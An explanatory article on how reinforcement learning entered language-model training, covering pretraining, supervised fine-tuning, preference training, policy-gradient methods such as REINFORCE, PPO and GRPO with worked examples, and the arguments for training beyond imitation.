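# Why reinforcement learning became central to training language models, and how it differs from RLHF and natural language processing

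## How a language model is trained, and where reinforcement learning enters

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written, and later train it to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of that later training uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning much older than chatbots. The system makes an attempt, the result receives a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For several years developers used reinforcement learning on language models as a light finishing step, but in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) reckons that it now takes more computing power, on balance, than the initial stage of training.

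### Tokens and the base model

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or a piece of a word. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens for the company's reasoning model. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

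Pretraining is the stage that first sets these probabilities. The training program runs the model on real text and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gave to each token that came next. The penalty at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a chance of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data, and the dataset can be enormous. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from the web, books, code and other documents. One trillion tokens of text take up three to five terabytes.

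Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. Instead of answering, a base model might add the same question about Germany and then about Italy. This is a good continuation by the standard of its training, since lists of questions are common on the web. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's behavior the same way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was predicting how the prompt would continue as "text on a random webpage". The same base model would very probably complete "The capital of France is" with the right city, because it has learned the fact even though it has not learned to answer questions reliably.

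### The stages of a training run

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, is one of the few developers that publish enough detail to follow a training run from beginning to end. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and calendar time used in each stage of training Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining used web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days, first on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and then on 1,024.

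Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens, and took about a day and a half. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but the team chose the text far more narrowly. It used its best pretraining data plus mathematics and code problems, question-and-answer material, instructions, and "thinking traces", in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. Another day of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. This kind of mid-training makes it less clear what counts as a base model. Lambert doubts that any base model still exists with almost no exposure to step-by-step reasoning, so the France example fits the GPT-3 of 2020 better than a base model of 2026.

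After that comes post-training, which covers everything done to turn the base model into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to prompts. These answers are written by people or, as in much of Olmo 3's data, by other models. The loss function barely changes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later stages of the older and much smaller OLMo 2, lists cross-entropy for both mid-training and SFT, but in SFT counts it only on the assistant's tokens. The model's behavior still changes visibly and by a large amount, because after SFT it responds to questions with answers.

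Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Training shifts probability toward the better answer and away from the worse one. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the stored pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answer people would prefer. Lambert says this stage mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. But Ettinger and colleagues claim that preference training in their own run improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone had reached.

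Reinforcement learning comes last in this sequence. It requires prompts and a way to score attempts at them, but no example answers to imitate. The model writes the attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an update called a policy gradient makes the better attempts more likely. For Olmo 3, the prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and many of the scores came from programs that check answers, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The first run took about five days. The team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and according to Lambert, who worked on the model, performance was still rising when they had to stop.

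This order is common, but some developers depart from it. Microsoft AI pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, mid-trained on another 3.55 trillion, and then went directly to reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. It trained three specialists this way: one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It used SFT as a main stage only after that, training a single model on the specialists' output to merge them, and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Several other developers in 2026 merge their specialists by on-policy distillation, in which teacher models score every token that a student model generates.

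### States, actions and rewards

Researchers developed the vocabulary of reinforcement learning for control problems long before they applied it to text. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "on below 70, off otherwise". The *environment* is the room, where the thermostat can influence the temperature but can't change the physics of heating and cooling. One complete run is an episode or *rollout*.

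At the start, the policy is random and the temperature swings about. Over many episodes, training strengthens the choices that led to more reward. The goal is to raise the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode, because the reward for a choice can be delayed. In a room at 60°F, turning on the heater earns nothing immediately because the room is still too cold, and the reward arrives several steps later. Training on the immediate reward alone would give no basis for choosing "on" over "off".

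These terms also apply to text. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt and every token generated so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is one complete attempt. The reward usually comes once, at the end. In Microsoft AI's runs, it comes from executing the code the model wrote, comparing its final answer with the known one, using a second model as a judge, or using a trained reward model.

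Reinforcement learning comes late in training because it needs some successful attempts to strengthen. A thermostat can begin at random because it has only two actions and will soon try a good one. A language model has 200,019 actions at each step, so its chance of hitting one particular ten-token answer by uniform guessing is about one in 10^53. The earlier stages bring the model to a point where some attempts succeed. Microsoft AI samples up to 128 attempts at each problem and keeps the problem only if between 10 and 80 percent of them succeed, since a group of attempts that nearly all fail, or nearly all pass, gives little to compare.

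### One choice or many

Writing an answer can be treated as one decision or as a sequence of decisions. Suppose a prompt asks for 7 × 8, and the model produces "56" with probability 0.6 and then the end token with probability 0.9. In the first description, the model chooses the whole answer at once, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and receives a reward of 1. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. In the second, the model makes two choices, receiving a reward of 0 for "56" and 1 for the end token. This is a Markov decision process, a chain of steps in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

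Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the general case. The probability that a policy π gives to an answer y for a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₀ | x) × π(y₁ | x, y₀) × π(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) × …

If the last token earns the reward for the whole answer and every other token earns zero, the rewards add up to the answer's reward. The token-level and whole-answer descriptions therefore have the same expected reward and the same best policies. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an update that makes the whole answer more likely gives each token's term equal weight. Microsoft AI's recipe gives each answer one score, which all its tokens share.

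Researchers still disagree about whether algorithms should treat each token or the whole answer as an action. Treating each token as an action lets an algorithm estimate how promising a half-finished answer is and credit or blame particular steps. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that this is wasted effort for RLHF, because the reward belongs to the complete answer and each chosen token determines the next state with certainty. It therefore treats the whole answer as one action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges the appeal of that simplification but notes that a reward function learned over individual steps can come to favor the intermediate steps that recur in preferred attempts, which a single score per answer cannot do. The argument in *Back to Basics* is most convincing for chat answers of a few hundred tokens. Microsoft's model can write up to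 128,000 tokens in one attempt, and a single score gives little information about which of them helped.

### When the surroundings respond

Under either description, plain text generation has almost no environment, because the text changes only when the model adds a token, and only by that token. A thermostat's room, by contrast, cools even when the thermostat does nothing.

Tools and users change this. A model repairing a bug, for example, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, and it receives a reward at the end if the tests pass. The file contents and the error message become part of the state, but the model did not choose them and could not have known them in advance. The same is true of a user's reply in a conversation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish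 two kinds of training. In the older kind, an episode begins with one prompt and ends after one response. In "agentic" reinforcement learning, an episode runs over many steps, tool results and messages change the state along the way, and the model sees only part of its environment, such as the files it has opened.

Their formal contrast relies heavily on the number of steps, one against many. That part is weaker than it looks because a single response can count as one step or several, as the 7 × 8 example shows. Whether anything outside the model helps determine the next state does not depend on how the steps are counted. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for training such agents, accordingly defines a step as a full round of interaction, consisting of an observation, an action by the model (which may be hundreds of tokens long) and an update of the environment.

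### From 2015 to late 2026

The chronology from 2017 on largely follows Lambert.

| Year | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 2015 | DeepMind's DQN plays Atari games; first neural text generators with reinforcement learning on whole sentences |
| 2016 | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol at Go |
| 2017 | The Transformer; reinforcement learning from human preferences in Atari games and simulated robotics |
| 2018 | GPT-1 and BERT |
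| 2019 | GPT-2; first RLHF on a language model |
| 2020 | GPT-3; RLHF for summarization |
| 2022 | InstructGPT (January); ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March); DPO (May) |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (September); Tülu 3 and the name RLVR (November) |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (January); OpenAI's o3; Claude Code |
| 2026 | Distillation from several specialist teachers; Reflection's Beam (October); Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November) |

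This history raises two questions. The first is why reinforcement learning became central to language-model training only in the mid-2020s, when the basic policy-gradient algorithm dates from 1992 and researchers were already applying it to text in 2015. The second is what "reinforcement learning", "RLHF", and "natural language processing" each mean, since people often use the terms interchangeably. Natural language processing is the field that studied text generation before the other two were applied to it.

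## What makes a training method reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model's parameters to make some texts more likely. They differ in where the texts come from and what determines the size and direction of each change.

### Two objectives, one form of gradient

SFT starts from a dataset of prompts x with example answers y\*. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss is the same as maximizing the average log-probability of the examples:

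J_SFT = average of log π(y\* | x), over pairs (x, y\*) in the dataset

Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the average reward r(x, y) of answers that the model writes itself:

J_RL = average of r(x, y), over prompts x in the dataset and answers y sampled from π

The second objective is harder to optimize because the reward often comes from a program, such as a test suite, which has no derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it requires derivatives only of the answers' probabilities.

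For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over every possible answer:

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

A change in the parameters alters the probabilities but not the reward of any given answer. The gradient ∇J, which is the direction of parameter change that raises J fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) r(x, y)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, so π ∇log π can replace ∇π:

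∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

The right-hand side is now an average over answers, weighted by how likely the model is to write them. A training program can estimate it by sampling a few answers from the model and averaging r ∇log π. If tools or users add text to the rollout, Lambert shows that their terms drop out of the gradient, because their probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters. The program therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works to calculate the gradient.

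The gradient for SFT is the average of ∇log π(y\* | x) over the dataset. This is the same expression with the reward fixed at 1 and with text that someone else wrote. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) therefore classifies SFT as an "off-policy" reinforcement learning algorithm, one that trains on text from a policy other than the current model.

SFT resembles reinforcement learning only in part. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own text, as in a policy gradient. This requires a reward of 1 for an exact match with the example and 0 for anything else, plus an extra weight of 1/π(y\* | x), the inverse of the probability the model gives the example. If that probability is one in a million, the weight is a million. An ordinary policy gradient has no such weight, and an answer that rare would almost never be sampled. SFT can therefore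 pull a model strongly toward text it would not have written, while reinforcement learning works on text the model already writes at least occasionally.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies the formula directly and subtracts a *baseline* b from the reward:

update ∝ (r − b) ∇log π(y | x)

The difference r − b estimates the *advantage*, or how much better an answer did than expected. Suppose a reward model scores answers between 8 and 10. With no baseline, training pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the worst, and favors good answers only by pushing them up more. With a baseline of 9, an answer that scores 10 becomes more likely and one that scores 8 becomes less likely.

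Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as b doesn't depend on the answer being scored. The extra term is Σ π b ∇log π = b Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline reduces variance, which is how much the estimate varies from one batch to the next. A simple baseline is the average reward in the batch. A variant called RLOO uses the average reward of the *other* answers to the same prompt, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

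Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has an implicit baseline of zero. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes this because every example gets the same maximal advantage, however well the model already handles the prompt. The criticism is fair but a little overstated, since the gradient ∇log π already shrinks as the probability of the example approaches one. The paper proposes using the model's current probability of success as the baseline instead.

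REINFORCE uses each batch for a single update. Generating text is expensive, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a way to take several steps on the same batch. The difficulty is that after the first step, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the text. Their algorithm, PPO, corrects for this with a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was sampled. It then limits how far the ratio can usefully move:

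objective per token = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here A is the advantage, and ε is typically 0.2. For a token that had probability 0.10 when it was sampled, raising the probability above 0.12 does not improve the objective further if the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. The limit applies only to movement in the desired direction, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still gets the full correction.

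Clipping made a large difference in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues ran each version on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same algorithm without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, mainly because it failed badly on one task.

PPO also usually trains a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial answer. If the critic predicts 0.3 before a reasoning step and 0.8 after it, that step gets credit of about 0.5, regardless of the rest of the answer. The drawback is having to train another network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds that a critic is hard to train on text because it has to be accurate at every token, but usually only the last token receives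 a reward.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which has no critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, and the original version also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

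### A worked example

Given the prompt "17 × 24", whose answer is 408, the model writes four answers, 408, 398, 418 and 384. A verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Suppose a toy model has one adjustable score for each of these four answers, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and starts at 25 percent for each. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds a quarter of each advantage to the matching score. This raises the probability of 408 to about 37 percent and lowers each wrong answer to about 21 percent. A real model shares its parameters across all prompts and trains with a learning rate closer to one in a million, so its probabilities change much less in one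 step.

If the model also wrote out its working, the +1.73 applies to every token of that working, including a mistake the model later corrected. Over many samples, such mistakes should get less reinforcement because they also appear in failed attempts.

The advantages depend on how many of the four answers are right:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
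|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update and the computing power used to write the answers is wasted.

This is why the choice of problems matters so much. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With four attempts, this probability is 88 percent for a problem the model solves half the time, but only 4 percent for one it solves one time in a hundred. Making 64 attempts raises the second figure to 47 percent, but requires 16 times as much sampling. Developers therefore look for problems the model sometimes solves, using success-rate filters like Microsoft AI's. The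 set of useful problems also changes during training, because the model can learn to always solve a problem that was hard at the start.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems where nearly all attempts get the same result. A single success in a group of G attempts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages in the group of four become +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Lambert sees a case for each version. The extra weight is a bias, but some of these problems are the hardest ones, where one or two correct attempts may be the most valuable in the batch.

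*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested which part of GRPO matters. It started from REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. In that version, a prompt with four wrong answers affects training because the update makes all four less likely. Removing such prompts gave the largest improvement. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. The paper attributes GRPO's performance mainly to ignoring all-wrong prompts. However, subtracting the group mean also cancels every all-wrong prompt, and the version that did only that failed to improve the reward, so filtering is probably only part of the explanation.

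### When a critic is worth its cost

After DeepSeek's R1 showed strong results with GRPO in early 2025, most open-source developers stopped using critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Scale AI, tested whether that was the right choice by comparing PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs. Only 96 of the runs involved language models. The others trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The language-model runs used a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks lasting up to 64 turns. Both methods used the same objective for the policy and the same number of rollouts per update, so the main difference was how they estimated advantages.

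The study's central idea is that a critic reduces noise but can introduce bias. When PPO relies on the critic's predictions in place of the final reward, a practice called bootstrapping, errors in those predictions tilt the gradient. Larger batches average out noise but leave the tilt. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of rollouts in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that an infinitely large batch would reach, where 1 is perfect. In an invented example, c = 0.8 and ν = 100 with a critic, and c = 1 and ν = 1,000 without one. With 10 rollouts, the gradient's alignment is 0.24 with the critic and 0.10 without it. With 10,000 rollouts, it is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. The alignments are equal at 1,500 rollouts.

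The training runs followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, while GRPO led or tied every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On the command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. GRPO overtook the versions of PPO that bootstrapped heavily, but in the language-model runs it only matched those that bootstrapped lightly.

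The critic was more useful on longer tasks. On the pendulum, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO at every batch size when an episode lasted 5 actions. It needed a batch of 256 to do so when an episode lasted 25 actions, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. Spreading a single reward over more actions makes the gradient noisier.

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO also have to include the compute used to train PPO's critic. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute. A critic therefore looks most useful when compute is limited or each rollout takes a lot of it.

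These results support that general pattern better than any particular crossover point. Wei and colleagues used one starting model per language task and a single training seed on the command-line tasks. They measured gradient alignment directly only in the control tasks. Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the grading tests, and PPO might do worse without that information.

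### Two tests for reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO estimate advantages differently, but both have the two properties that separate reinforcement learning from imitation. A training method for language models counts as reinforcement learning if it passes two tests:

1. The training text comes from the current model.
2. A score for that text, and not a target text, drives the update.

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO pass both tests, and SFT fails both. The first test separates *on-policy* training, which uses text just sampled from the model being trained, from *offline* training, which uses a fixed dataset collected beforehand. DPO normally trains on stored pairs of answers, so it fails the first test.

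*DeepSeekMath* defines reinforcement learning more broadly. It writes each method's gradient as an average over tokens, with each token's ∇log π multiplied by a "gradient coefficient". The methods differ in where their text and reward come from, and in the coefficient. The first four columns of the table below follow this comparison, and the last column applies the two tests.

| Method | Source of the text | Source of the reward | Gradient coefficient | Passes both tests? |
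|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed set of example answers | None | Always 1 | No |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The model as it was after SFT | A rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | No |
| DPO | The model as it was after SFT | A rule, or human preference | Larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly | No |
| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | The current model | A rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Yes |
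| PPO | The current model | A reward model | The advantage of each token | Yes |
| GRPO | The current model | A reward model | The group-relative advantage, plus a penalty term | Yes |

*DeepSeekMath* describes all six methods as direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. This is mathematically consistent, but it also makes SFT a form of reinforcement learning, so the term no longer distinguishes imitation from other training methods.

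The first test is narrower than usage in the wider field. Lambert notes in his textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that DQN, the system that played Atari games, learned from stored experience, and researchers still count it as reinforcement learning. The narrower definition suits language models because nearly all the reinforcement learning methods used on them are policy gradients, whose derivation assumes the current model generated the text, and because the source of the text affects results.

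### Rejection sampling and expert iteration

Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning is the hardest case to classify. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. In the "17 × 24" example, the method keeps 408 and trains on it. The training code is the same as for SFT, which suggests that the method is imitation.

Rejection sampling updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. REINFORCE then gives the wrong answers a weight of zero, leaving only ∇log π of the correct answer, divided by four. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also equates the two. Rejection sampling passes the second test because it uses a score to select the correct answer, even though that answer looks like a target text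 by the time it reaches the loss function.

Whether a method passes the first test depends on how often the model writes new answers. If developers sample once and then train on those answers for a long time, only the first update uses text from the current model. The method is then offline and is better classed as not reinforcement learning. If they sample again after each round of training, the method is *expert iteration*, which Xiong and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Anthony, Tian and Barber. With short rounds it passes both tests, and Xiong and colleagues call their version "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for language models.

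STaR, a related method from 2022, fits the definition of reinforcement learning less well. After each round, it restarts training from the original model, so it trains that model on text written by a different version. For difficult problems, it also puts the answer in the prompt and has the model write reasoning that leads to it, but the model will not have that hint when someone uses it.

*DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of fresh samples on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model. The results were similar early in training, but training on fresh answers gave clearly better results later. This is expected, because the current model starts out almost identical to the original and diverges from it as training proceeds.

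GRPO did even better in that experiment, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to its ability to make wrong answers less likely and to vary the size of each adjustment. But GRPO also took its rewards from a trained reward model, while the fine-tuning runs used a rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those abilities.

Xiong and colleagues used the same correctness check for both methods and found a much smaller gap. Their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 23.6 percent accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. Repeated rejection sampling raised this to 52.3 percent, PPO to 52.5 and GRPO to 56.3. Adding PPO's ratio and clipping to rejection sampling raised its score to 56.1. At least in this setting, a model can get nearly all the improvement without training on its failures.

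Training on failures seems to matter more as training goes on. Rejection sampling improved faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues found that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had dropped quickly. Training only on successes concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds, so it becomes less likely to discover new ones. A gap of 0.2 points is tiny, but it might widen in longer runs.

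### Training on slightly stale samples

Applied strictly, the first test would exclude most reinforcement learning in practice. PPO normally updates the model several times on each batch, so after the first update the text comes from a slightly older version of the model. Lambert describes these algorithms as derived on-policy but usually run slightly off-policy.

In synchronous training, every rollout in a batch must finish before the update can begin, so many processors sit idle while the longest answers finish. To avoid this wait, an asynchronous system continues generating text while the model trains, which widens the gap between the version of the model that wrote a sample and the version being trained on it. *DORA* (2026) states the usual safeguard, a limit of K updates between the two versions.

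*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates two sources of delay. The model can change while a rollout is still in progress, and a finished rollout can wait in a queue. The simple remedy of discarding the oldest samples would remove hard problems more often than easy ones, because hard problems tend to need longer rollouts.

Training can tolerate more or less delay depending on the correction. In the *GAC* (2026) experiments, ordinary GRPO got worse as the delay grew and collapsed at a delay of 32 updates. With a correction to the gradients, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a delay of 16 updates scored 53.7 percent on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8 percent for synchronous training. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the weight of old samples and their advantage estimates. It reports gains that persist at a delay of 64 updates, and training 1.7 times as fast as synchronous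 PPO.

The first test is therefore better stated as whether the model keeps producing new training text as it changes, because no fixed number of updates can mark where reinforcement learning ends. In an asynchronous run, each update affects what the model writes next, and that text becomes training data after a delay. A dataset collected once doesn't change in response to training, even if the model wrote all of it.

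## Learning by imitation, and the arguments that it is not enough

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation in an exact sense. Its loss is lowest when the model gives every answer the same probability as the people or models that wrote the examples. The cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = KL(demonstrators ‖ model) + entropy of the demonstrators

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over text drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The entropy term measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are, and training can't change it, so lowering the loss always moves the model closer to the demonstrators.

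Imitation is efficient because a demonstration of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 targets, while a reward at the end of an answer provides one number. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier projects that got strong reasoning from only 817 or 1,000 worked solutions. SFT also prepares a model for reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the model needed SFT to make its output format stable enough for a verifier. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), the base models struggled to earn any reward on two puzzle games without SFT, so training began with ten steps of it.

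Demonstrations can teach methods as well as formats. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The solutions included failed attempts, checks and changes of approach. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.5 percent on competition mathematics and from 44.1 to 53.0 percent on graduate-level science questions, although the examples contained no science.

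Researchers have nevertheless given four main reasons to go beyond imitation.

### Errors that compound

A demonstration shows what an expert does, but only in situations the expert reached. After a mistake, the model may be in a situation the examples don't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable error, and errors are independent, a 500-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. To succeed half the time, the model would need an error rate below 0.14 percent. Reinforcement learning addresses the problem by training the model in the situations its own choices lead to.

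The calculation assumes that every error is unrecoverable. If the model repairs nine errors out of ten, the rate of unrecoverable errors falls to 0.1 percent and the model completes the same task 61 percent of the time. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, also doubt that the argument carries over from robotics to text. A language model can only append tokens, so practice on its own mistakes can't teach it to recover unless it has some way to backtrack.

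Written reasoning provides one, because the model can state that a step was wrong and try another. The best objection to the argument is that demonstrations can teach this too, as the Countdown result suggests. But with the same kind of training, InternLM2.5, an older 20-billion-parameter model, improved only from 53.7 to 54.5 percent in mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning the method.

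Sokoban, one of the puzzle games that Lin and colleagues used, gives a small direct test of imitation. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. A Qwen model trained only on an expert's next moves solved 98 percent of puzzles like those in its training, with up to 30 moves allowed, so compounding errors did little damage on familiar puzzles. It solved 35 percent of puzzles with a second box, and 19 percent when the grid was larger as well. A model trained with reinforcement learning did no better on these harder puzzles, solving 36 and 10 percent. However, it was rewarded for matching the expert's move, so it couldn't learn from solving puzzles in its own way.

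### Asserting what the model has not learned

John Schulman of OpenAI, lead author on the PPO paper, made a different argument in a 2023 talk, and Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote it up that April in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The argument is about questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining, rather than tasks like summarizing a supplied text or writing a story.

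Suppose one of the examples pairs a question about who was mayor of a small town in 1931 with the correct name. If the base model learned that fact in pretraining, SFT strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact. If it didn't, the same update trains the model to give a name confidently without knowing the answer. The model might just memorize this pair, which does little harm. But the better it generalizes from such examples, the more it learns to make up answers. The people who write the examples can't leave these questions out, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

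Reinforcement learning gives made-up answers low scores because they are usually wrong, so over time training favors answers based on learned facts, or declining to answer. Goldberg considers this the core reason for reinforcement learning. He was never convinced by the more common complaint that SFT penalizes harmless differences in wording, since SFT works well in practice. He gives more weight to the argument about negative feedback. A learner that sees only chosen examples can settle on a wrong rule if the teacher leaves out the examples that would correct it, but a learner that can test its own guesses will discover the error.

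Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, that threshold is 75 percent. With c = 0, the usual reward for correctness alone, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, so training encourages the guessing that Goldberg wants to prevent. He proposes a graded reward of this kind and warns that it is hard to get right. He also notes that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen "I don't know" if the model never writes it, and suggests teaching that answer first with SFT.

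The best objection is that developers can estimate what a model has learned by asking it each question ten times and comparing its answers with the correct one. Where it mostly fails, they can write "I don't know" as the target. SFT on those targets would teach the model to abstain, so reinforcement learning isn't strictly necessary. Most of the argument still holds, though, because the targets now depend on the model's own answers and on checking them.

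The published comparisons hardly test this point. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics examples, its score on HaluEval, a benchmark about made-up content, rose from 54.7 to 72.8 percent, but those examples taught reasoning rather than unfamiliar facts.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than completing one. If answers in general are also easier to check than to write, a training program could learn to recognize good ones from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write them. It could then use that check to guide the search for better answers.

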